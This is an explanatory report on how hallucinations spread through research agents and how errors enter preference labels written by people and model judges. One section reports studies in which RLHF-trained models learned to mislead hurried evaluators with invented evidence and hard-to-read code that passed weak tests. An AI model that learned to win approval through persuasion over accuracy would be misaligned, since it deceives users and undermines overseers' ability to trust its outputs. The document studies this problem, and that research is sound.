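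Hirsch and colleagues report that hallucinations make up a smaller share of the mistakes made by components later in the process. They do not claim that every later component makes fewer mistakes. In AI-Q, 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes were hallucinations, compared with 79% of the researcher's. In MS-Agent, the share was 92% for the researcher, 78% for the reporter and zero for the orchestrator.

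Multiplying these shares by the mistake rates gives the share of sentences that contained hallucinations. In AI-Q, this was about 56% of the researcher's sentences and 10% of the orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, it was at most 0.9% for the searcher's summaries, 43% for the researcher, 48% for the reporter and zero for the orchestrator. The rate in MS-Agent rises until the last step, where the orchestrator edits an existing draft and so has less opportunity to introduce hallucinations.

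Hirsch and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models used for each component. AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2 and its researcher on a much smaller Nvidia model, while MS-Agent used GPT-5 only for its orchestrator. TrajectoryKit used gpt-oss-20b throughout, and most of its mistakes at every stage were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues call this evidence observational because they did not vary the model within a system.

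Zhan and colleagues changed the model in one agent, Salesforce's, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. On 20 tasks, the share of propagated errors that came late in the process barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%. Because this figure is a share, it doesn't show whether GPT-5 made fewer propagated errors.

### How an invented claim reaches the report

The test of each component assumes that the component's inputs are correct, so an orchestrator passes if it accurately repeats an invented claim with the citation it was given. To find such cases, Hirsch and colleagues traced each sentence in the final report that its citation did not support back through the notes and summaries.

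One AI-Q report covered the US Space Force's monitoring of the space between the Earth and the Moon. A search summary stated that a new office would share its tracking data with NASA and other partners through joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim and cited the pages, and the orchestrator included a shorter version in the report, so the reader received a false claim with citations to real articles on the right subject. In another report, the researcher invented a set of commands for a Google cloud service. The orchestrator reduced them to a general statement that the service could schedule capacity, which made the invention harder to notice.

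Such cases were a minority. Hirsch and colleagues attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator and only 14.8% to the researcher, even though the researcher made mistakes far more often. Their method probably understates the researcher's share, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first component that made a mistake. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then loses its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. When the orchestrator was instructed not to use uncited information, its own citation errors fell, and the researcher's share of the remaining errors rose to 23.0%.

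Hirsch and colleagues also tried giving the orchestrator the snippets instead of the researcher's notes. On 50 questions, the share of citations that supported their sentences rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The overall quality score barely changed. The evidence for the second improvement is weaker than for the first, because both of its percentages have standard errors of about four points.

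### Whether errors compound

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, warn that a single misleading snippet can spread through an agent's reasoning and undermine the whole task. A simple calculation makes the danger look severe. If an agent takes ten steps, gets each one right 95% of the time, and fails if any step is wrong, its chance of success is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

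With 50 steps it would be about 8%.

The figures from Hirsch and colleagues allow a rough test of this reasoning. AI-Q's researcher got 29.2% of sentences right and its orchestrator 69.1%. If every mistake survived, multiplying these rates would give the share of sentences in the final report with adequate citations, about 20%. The actual share was 58.7%. The same calculation, starting with the researcher, predicts 17% for MS-Agent, which reached 28.5%, and 4% for TrajectoryKit, which reached 7.1%. The rates for each stage and the share for the final report do not measure exactly the same thing, because a note can have a citation error that does not affect the report. Still, AI-Q did far better than multiplication predicts. Its orchestrator did not have to use every sentence in the notes, and it also received the original snippets, so it could write from those.

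Zhan and colleagues studied propagation more directly, using 100 tasks chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. In the five agents whose plans were visible, 22% to 32% of claims were fabricated or attributed to the wrong source, but only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions, such as a new search, depended on an earlier hallucination. Although errors in the automatic checks could considerably affect rates this low, most false claims did not redirect the research. The measure of planned actions leaves out later claims that repeat an earlier false one.

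In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the few errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the process. On questions with one definite answer, the earliest error behind a wrong result was often a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary. Checking the first summaries is therefore likely to prevent more damage than checking the same number of later ones.

Agents can also recover from many tool-use mistakes. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, recorded every step that MiroThinker-30B, an open model, took while answering four sets of questions. On GAIA, a set of multi-step questions, it took about 42 steps per task, and only 27.9% of the steps were free of errors such as choosing the wrong tool. If a single error were enough to fail a task, it would almost never have succeeded, but it answered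 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, a harder test of web browsing, 75.1% of its steps were free of such errors, yet it answered only 17% of the questions correctly.

The simple calculation rests on the false assumption that every error survives and spoils the result. If later steps correct or ignore four out of five errors, the effective error rate falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the chance of success after ten steps rises from 60% to 90%.

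The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If all ten steps rely on the same page, they are right or wrong together, and the chance that all ten are right stays at 95%. However, comparing the steps with one another would not reveal an error in that page, because they would all contain the same error.

The recovery on GAIA is stronger evidence about tool errors than about false claims. An agent that uses the wrong tool often gets an error message or an empty result and can try something else, but a false summary comes with no such warning. If the original page is no longer in the model's input, a later component can check the summary only against its own knowledge, which is least likely to help with an obscure fact.

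## Preference labels from people who cannot check the facts

Someone who labels preference data often can't check a claim any better than a research agent that has only a summary. The labeller usually has no documents and only a few minutes to choose between two answers. If the answers disagree about an unfamiliar fact, the labeller can look it up or pick the answer that sounds better.

### Confident wording and missed errors

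*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects the errors people notice. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers told the models to be cautious and uncertain for some outputs, as if they did not know the topic, and authoritative, assertive and persuasive for others. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions marked the errors, and the researchers marked 300 of the 1,500 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

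| Tone requested | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowdworkers marked errors in assertive outputs less than a third as often as in cautious ones, while the researchers found errors in assertive outputs about twice as often as in cautious ones. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

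The researchers' percentages are consistent with just 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that crowdworkers overlooked more errors in assertive text is better. The gap between the rates at which researchers and crowdworkers marked errors grew from about 5 points for cautious text to 22 for assertive text, and the standard error of that increase is roughly 8 points. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own error labels are not strictly unbiased.

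Crowdworkers missed these errors even though the instructions told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, the worker had to check both answers for seven types of error.

Labellers who give only an overall preference have even less reason to check. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group to mark ten types of error in 900 outputs and a different group to rate the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. A regression estimated that refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less.

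These estimates cover only the factual errors that crowdworkers noticed. If the crowdworkers missed as many here as in the experiment on tone, the average factual error probably lowers the rating by even less than these estimates suggest, because a rater who was not looking for errors is unlikely to react to one that a checker overlooked.

Assertiveness correlated with higher ratings, at 0.68, but this may be partly because good answers also strike people as more assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence that a confident tone raises ratings. Assertive outputs were rated slightly higher than those written without an instruction, and cautious outputs were rated lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which probably explains some of the low ratings.

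### Wrong answers in a preference dataset

Published preference data also contains factual errors. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, used GPT-4o to find the mathematics questions in HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset. Three annotators checked the preferred answers to 50 of these questions, drawn at random, and found that more than 40% were wrong. In one example, the preferred answer gave the square root of 9 as 3.16, while the rejected answer gave it as 3.

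With only 50 examples, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the true rate among these questions could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. The rate for the whole dataset could be very different, because the models that wrote these answers were weak at arithmetic and the sample contains no questions about history or medicine.

A wrong preferred answer also does not always mean a wrong label. Another of the published examples asks for z in 23z + 3 = 10. The preferred answer is 0.7, the rejected one is 2.6, and the correct value is about 0.3. The labeller defensibly chose the closer of two wrong answers, but training on the pair still makes 0.7 more likely relative to 2.6 and does not teach the correct value. The audit does not count how often the rejected answer was correct, so it cannot show how often labellers chose a wrong answer over a correct one.

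Labellers could have checked most of these sums in seconds, so the errors reflect a lack of care, or a form that made them choose between two bad answers, more than an inability to check. Góral and colleagues also gave 50 people an arithmetic quiz in which three of the 30 questions had no correct option. Participants could type their own answer, but 14 of them failed to spot any of the three. The count of 14 may be slightly off, because the paper's average score does not fit its other counts. Góral and colleagues note that Meta let the annotators for its Llama 3 models write a better answer when neither option was good enough. That would solve the square root case, but it can't help a labeller who does not realise that both answers are wrong.

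### Random and systematic errors

Random errors weaken a preference in the labels but rarely reverse it. Suppose careful labellers would prefer answer A to answer B with probability *P*, and each label then has a probability *e* of being flipped by accident. The share of labels that favour A becomes

(1 − *e*)*P* + *e*(1 − *P*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*P*

If *P* is 80% and one label in five is flipped, A still wins 68% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead shrinks from about 1.4 points to 0.75, but the order stays the same as long as *e* is below one half. To detect the preference as reliably as before, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times at an error rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

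Now suppose one answer hesitantly gives the lighthouse's true height of 13 metres and the other confidently gives 31. Labellers check the fact in 30% of cases and then choose correctly. In the other 70% they go by tone and pick the confident answer 80% of the time. The true answer wins

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%

of the comparisons, so the best-fitting reward model scores the false answer about 0.24 points higher. With 100 labels, the true answer would still win a majority by luck about one time in ten. With 1,000 labels, the chance is below one in 10,000. Collecting more labels makes the false ranking more certain.

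Majority voting also makes the problem worse. If three labellers judge each pair in this way and the majority decides, the true answer wins only 41% of the time. There is a 66% chance that at least one of the three checks the fact, and if that labeller showed the source to the other two, the true answer would win about 69% of the time overall. This assumes that the three decide independently whether to check, but for an obscure fact they may all fail to find a source.

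In this example, the true answer wins a majority once labellers check more than 37.5% of pairs, so raising the share checked from 30% to 40% would reverse the ranking. The percentages are illustrative, but the real share may be below 30% for confident answers, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked errors in assertive text at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

A reward model trained on the same labels also learns to reward a confident tone in general. When the confident answer is the true one, it wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86% of comparisons. Suppose the reward model adds some points for a confident tone and some for truth. To fit both the 86% and the 44%, it must give about 1.03 points for confidence and 0.79 for truth. A policy with the right answer gets the highest reward for stating it confidently, which does little harm. But a policy without the right answer also gets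 more reward for a confident guess than for a hesitant one, so the damage is greatest on questions where the policy ought to abstain. If the reward model cannot recognise the fact either, the difference in reward depends only on tone.

### Learning to convince the labeller

So far the answers have been fixed, but during reinforcement learning the policy can adapt its answers to the labellers' habits. When labellers cannot tell whether an answer is right, it only has to seem right to win their approval, and on hard questions that may be easier to achieve. Training on such labels would then make the policy better at convincing people without making it more accurate. Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) is an early source for this argument. The argument assumes only that some wrong answers are more convincing than others and that the reward favours them, not that the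 model intends to deceive anyone.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, argue that people with limited time make certain mistakes, a reward model trained on their judgments inherits those mistakes, and the policy learns to exploit them and so mislead people. The last step is the least certain, because a policy might find answers that score highly through some quirk of the reward model but that people would reject as absurd. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the trained policies on people.

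Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choose between two answers to a question about it and argue for the choice. They used two different reward models, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. In a second task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this reward because their evaluators usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

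For each task, people judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. Readers had three minutes and could see the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The false-positive rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | False positives before training | False positives after training |
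|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, but the trained models became better at defending wrong answers. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence, but afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

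Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. A model trained with actual correctness as its reward became more accurate and misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the result.

However, the readers had little chance of checking properly, because a 5,000-token passage is more than 3,500 words, several times what most people can read in three minutes. Even for answers produced before training, they misjudged 41–43%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The results therefore apply more to hurried labellers than to people with time to read the source. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators, and its evidence for an increase in errors is borderline (p = 0.049).

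### Objections to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a more serious problem. Neither reward model in the reading task received the passage. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could not determine whether the argument was true.

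The policy also had too little information. The training code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated 86–89% of the shortened ones as insufficient to settle the question. With no way to find the right answer, the policy could earn more reward only by arguing better. In their reproduction of the original training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

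Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences as the reward and gave both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they ran another test with the new model and prompts but with the passages cut or missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. In the reproduction, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this test it did not. They blame that fall entirely on the missing text, but it disappeared while the text was still missing, so the older model or the old prompts must have contributed.

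They also did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected policy's remaining errors are. But only 28% of its answers were wrong, so even if people still accepted 70% of those, about 20% of all answers would be wrong but accepted. In the original experiment, where about half the answers were wrong, the figure would be 35%. Giving the grader better information can therefore reduce the harm even if the policy's wrong answers remain just as persuasive.

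The criticism applies less strongly to programming. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they do not dispute the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

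In their reply, Wen and colleagues defend leaving out the passages as a deliberate choice. They argue that real labellers cannot check long documents in a few minutes, and that a reward model without the document imitates such a labeller. This is a reasonable model of someone who never checks anything, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention that the passages were missing. The argument also does not justify cutting the passages from the policy's input, since a developer would normally give the policy the documents even if the labellers had no time to check them.

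The reward model's access to the facts may explain why the two sets of results differ. Training made the policy more persuasive but no more accurate when the reward model had no access, and much more accurate when it had full access. Most human labelling falls between these cases, and neither experiment shows how much access is enough. The programming task is the closest to partial access because its reward came from real but incomplete tests, and people's false positives still rose by 18 points.

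### Help from search and AI systems

Developers could give labellers better tools, such as search engines or suggestions from another model. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers showed that a search engine is of limited use to someone with only a minute or two per answer. Model suggestions save time, but people may accept wrong ones.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people extracted greenhouse gas emissions figures from tables in company reports. Participants saw suggested values, presented as coming from an AI system, and decided whether each was right. The table in front of them contained everything they needed, so the values were much easier to check than an unfamiliar claim in a chatbot's answer.

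Requiring some participants to supply the correct value whenever they flagged an error made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The Llama 3 approach of letting annotators write a better answer could carry the same risk. If rejecting both options means more typing, some labellers will probably decide that one of them is good enough. Beck and colleagues suggest designing the review process to counteract such shortcuts. For preference data, a "both wrong" button with no further questions would take labellers almost no effort to use.

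Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a participant's attitude to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptical participants caught more errors, while those who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions. A developer who recruits labellers mainly from enthusiastic AI users may therefore get less reliable labels.

Suggestions can also make the remaining errors more systematic. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who annotated without suggestions made fairly random errors, while those who corrected automatic suggestions made more systematic ones. Agreement between labellers is then a poor measure of quality, because people who saw the same wrong suggestion may all accept it. A smaller number of shared errors can do more damage than a larger number of random ones, since extra labels average out only the random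 ones. If the suggestions come from a model similar to the policy, labellers may also approve the errors the policy is most likely to make. This problem is more direct when a model writes the labels itself.

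## Preference labels written by models

A model can label preference data at a small fraction of the cost of human annotation. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $0.67 for one human annotation and puts the cost of scoring a sample with GPT-4o's help at about half a cent. Developers can therefore afford far more labels, but when one model writes them all, a gap in its knowledge can affect every label.

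UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset from Cui, Yuan and colleagues, contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models. GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether an answer's confidence matches its accuracy) and helpfulness. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) classifies 49% of the prompts as requests for information, so many of the labels depend on facts.

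### From scores to pairs

Reward models and DPO usually learn from pairs, so developers have to convert the scores. A common method averages the four scores, takes the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and picks one of the others as the rejected one. Here are invented scores for two answers about the lighthouse:

| Answer | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
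|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 metres, in one short sentence | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 31 metres, with a page of local history | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |

In this example the judge detects the mistake and deducts two points, but the false answer still wins. The preference pair records only which answer won, so a policy trained on it learns to prefer the answer with the wrong height.

Faulty scores can also reverse a label. In UltraFeedback, each answer had an overall score out of ten and a written critique. In 2023 the data-labelling company Argilla noticed that some answers had a score of 10 next to a very negative critique, and narrowed the problem down to roughly 2,000 examples. Hugging Face had already used the overall scores to make the pairs for its Zephyr model. Argilla released new pairs based on the average of the four separate ratings, and the dataset's creators later corrected the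 overall scores. A further cleaned release removed prompts taken from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because they would have put some of the test questions in a model's training data.

Cui and colleagues report that GPT-4's preferences agreed with people's 59–68% of the time. If each comparison is a choice between two answers, random guessing would agree about 50% of the time. GPT-4 was not necessarily at fault in most of the disagreements, since people also disagree with one another about style. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in assertive text, so a judge that caught those errors would have agreed with them less often.

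### Checking the pairs with another model

Djuhera and colleagues re-scored UltraFeedback and four other preference datasets with a separate reward model, FsfairX. In UltraFeedback and three of the others, FsfairX gave the answer labelled as preferred the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. FsfairX's developers trained it on a mixture of preference datasets, which may have included some of the same labels.

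When two graders disagree about a pair in which one answer is better, exactly one of them is wrong, so the error rates of GPT-4 and the reward model must add up to at least 20–30% on such pairs. The total is higher if both sometimes make the same mistake, which this comparison cannot detect. Some disagreements probably involve answers of nearly equal quality. HelpSteer, whose scores come from people, had a similar rate of disagreement, so the result does not show that model labels are worse than human ones.

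Djuhera and colleagues then left out the disputed pairs when they combined the five datasets into a new one, UltraMix. They trained eight models on it, and all eight averaged higher over 14 benchmarks than when trained on TuluDPO, the original dataset with the best average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 56.0 with UltraMix, 54.0 with TuluDPO and 51.4 with UltraFeedback. However, Djuhera and colleagues also filtered by the quality and difficulty of the prompts, removed duplicates and adjusted the mix of subjects. They report that no single filter was enough, so the improvement cannot be credited to removing the disputed pairs alone.

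Llama's largest gain from TuluDPO to UltraMix was on TruthfulQA, where its score rose from 56.8 to 63.3. That gain may not come from better factual labels, because training on a dataset made up entirely of programming questions also raised Llama's score, from 46.8 to 56.2, and those pairs can have taught it little about common misconceptions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gain from TuluDPO to UltraMix was only about one point.

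Lee, Kim and colleagues look for suspect labels by comparing the dataset's scores with other measures of quality, such as each answer's similarity to one written by GPT-4o. They measure the match with cosine similarity, which can be high even when the two sets of scores rank the answers differently. If the labels for four answers are 5, 4, 4 and 3 and the other scores are 3, 4, 4 and 5, the ranking is reversed, but the cosine similarity is still 0.94. A factual error that GPT-4 and GPT-4o share would also make a wrong label look consistent.

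### Judging without knowing the answer

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on what it learned in training. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges do better on questions they can answer themselves. Eleven judge models answered questions from several datasets, then marked the answers of three generally weaker models as correct or incorrect. One dataset was MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The study used 1,400 of these, which gave 4,200 answers to mark.

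Lin and colleagues measured the judges with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that the judge accepts). Judges scored between 86 and 91 on the MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly themselves, and between 33 and 55 on those they had got wrong.

Much of this gap may come from using F1 as the measure. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, its F1 score is 90. If only 20% are right, its F1 score falls to 51, although the judge is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Questions that a strong judge gets wrong are usually hard for weaker models too, so most of the answers to them are probably wrong.

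To address this problem, Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly, controlling for whether the answer under review was right. On MMLU-Pro it was between 0.13 and 0.29. Their conclusion that the two abilities are largely independent is too strong, because the correlation was positive for every judge and even a weak correlation can matter. If a judge can answer half the questions and gives the right verdict 75% of the time, an ordinary correlation of 0.25 would mean that it judges correctly about 86% of the time on questions it can answer and 64% on the others.

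Judges also accepted other models' wrong answers to questions that the judges themselves had answered correctly. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 rejected only about 60% of these answers. All eleven judges were too lenient on MMLU-Pro, where the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points above the true share.

One remedy is to put the judge's own answer in the prompt as a reference. This raised the correlation between answering and judging by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, it improved the verdicts of judges that could answer more than half the questions. But a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one because the two do not match, so the method is best suited to subjects where the judge's own answers are usually correct.

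In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) study judge models on business and finance questions, where correctness matters more than style. They point out that much of the appeal of judge models comes from their strong correlation with people's stylistic preferences, which is weak evidence that they can recognise a correct answer. A developer can provide some of what the paper's subtitle calls "human grounding" by having a person write the reference answer.

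### References that contradict the judge

A judge may not follow the reference it receives. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this with 13 judges and questions from four datasets. They replaced the original reference with a wrong one, either plausible or random, and told the judges to grade by the reference they were given. For one question, the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible wrong reference was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and the random one was Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football. Half of the candidate answers matched the reference.

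The largest drops in accuracy were on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy with original references | With random wrong references | Drop with plausible wrong references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 13.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 22.0 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 19.1 points |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 3.5 points |
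| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.3 points |

The judges often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, so Llama, which scored 36.2%, must also have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference.

GPT-5's accuracy did not fall by more than three points on any of the four datasets, so not all judges have this weakness. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop with random references on SciQ from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.

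These results are less worrying for factual labels than they first appear, because the substituted references were false and a judge that ignored them was often factually correct. The greater danger for preference data is that a judge will reject a true reference because it has learned something false.

Another experiment bears on that danger. When a judge's own answer to a question differed from the original reference, Lee, Hwang and colleagues used the judge's answer as the new reference. Grading accuracy was nearly the same with either reference. They take this as evidence that judges fail when a reference conflicts with what the judges have learned. But it also means that the judges graded about as well when the reference contradicted their own answers, perhaps because those answers were only guesses. Accuracy also dropped less for obscure names and fast-changing facts, where the judges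 had probably learned an answer less firmly. A correct reference should therefore help most when the judge has not learned the answer, and least when it has firmly learned a false one.

### Several judges with the same errors

Writing references for 64,000 prompts would be expensive, so developers may instead take a majority vote among several model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite this figure in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of grading errors in reinforcement learning.

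If *k* judges make independent errors, averaging their votes divides the variance by *k*. If the errors of each pair of judges have an average correlation of φ, the variance falls by less, and the panel is worth only

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found a correlation of 0.391. The panel was therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

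Agreement among the judges was therefore weak evidence that a verdict was correct. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with more definite labels, they were equivalent to 1.99. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for UltraFeedback,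 where ten open models were equivalent to 3.36 independent judges.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets and practically tied with it on the fourth, but a developer needs correct labels to find out which judge is best. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on e-commerce labels, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. Together they were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but they still did better than any single combination.

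The evidence on how to choose a more varied panel is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference on the sentence task, where the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. The best stable method Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap with independent judges.

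Some developers might keep only the pairs on which all the judges agree. That would remove many of the random errors but leave the shared ones, so a larger proportion of the remaining errors would be systematic.

### Test labels from the same judges

Developers normally find a reward model's mistakes by testing it, but models also wrote some of the test labels. According to Kohli, the factuality labels in RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark for reward models, come from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude. He used the original RewardBench instead because testing judges related to those models against these labels would be circular.

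Requiring two judges to agree removes fewer false labels when the judges tend to make the same errors. Suppose each judge labels 10% of answers wrongly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of answers. With a correlation of 0.588, which Kohli measured between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the sentence task, both would be wrong on 6.3%. After the benchmark's creators discarded the answers on which the judges disagreed, about 7% of the remaining labels would be false, compared with about 1% if the errors were independent.

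A perfectly accurate reward model would then score only 93% on those labels, while one that had learned the same errors as the two judges could score 100%. These percentages are illustrative, since the error rate of RewardBench 2's labels may be much lower. The risk of an inflated score is greatest for a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels, because it may have learned the same errors that the test's labels contain.

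### Correcting model labels with a human sample

Developers can also have people label a small random sample of the pairs and use the differences to correct the rest. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes a version of this for DPO. The general idea is easiest to see for a single number, such as the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins. Let *h* be 1 if a person prefers the longer answer and 0 otherwise, and let *a* be the same for the judge. With *n* pairs in the human sample, the corrected share is

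judge's share over all pairs + (1/*n*) × Σ(*h* − *a*)

If the judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of all pairs, but people in the sample choose it 10 percentage points less often than the judge, the corrected share is 60%.

For DPO, developers apply the correction to the training loss. Let *d* be the policy's implied reward for answer A minus its reward for answer B, and let *h* and *a* now be 1 when A is preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, changing a label from B to A changes the loss by exactly −*d*. The corrected loss is therefore

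average loss on the judge's labels − (1/*n*) × Σ(*h* − *a*)*d*

If the judge favours A too often, the last term pushes the policy back towards B.

The number of human labels needed depends on how often the judge agrees with people. The table shows how many are needed to estimate a share near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point. These figures hold if the judge's labels are practically unlimited and the judge has no overall bias towards either answer. In the last column, the judge's labels are given less weight when they are less informative.

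| Agreement with people | Human labels alone | With the correction above | With the best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 2,500 | 3,200 | about 2,200 |
| 80% | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 1,000 | 900 |

At 68%, the top of the range reported for UltraFeedback, the simple correction needs more human labels than ignoring the judge. The best weighting saves only about 13%. The correction becomes worthwhile when the judge is already good. Kohli cites a related proof about evaluation, that no correction can reduce the need for true labels by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

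These numbers apply to a single average over the whole dataset. If the judge is reliable on famous buildings but not on obscure ones, correcting the average will leave errors in both groups. A separate correction for obscure buildings needs its own sample of human labels. The sample must also resemble the pairs being corrected, or the developer must reweight it to account for the differences.

The method also assumes that the human labels are right. If hurried labellers prefer the confident answer of 31 metres and the judge correctly prefers 13, the correction removes the judge's accuracy as if it were a bias. The sample therefore has to come from people with the time and sources to check each fact, and their labels will cost much more than $0.67 a pair.

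## A reward model asked about facts it does not know

Accurate labels do not guarantee an accurate reward model. A labeller may confirm that a claim about a minor politician is true, but a reward model that learned nothing about that politician in pretraining has no knowledge to connect with the label. During reinforcement learning, it must still score claims about other people it learned nothing about. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how models respond to such inputs.

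### The blind guess

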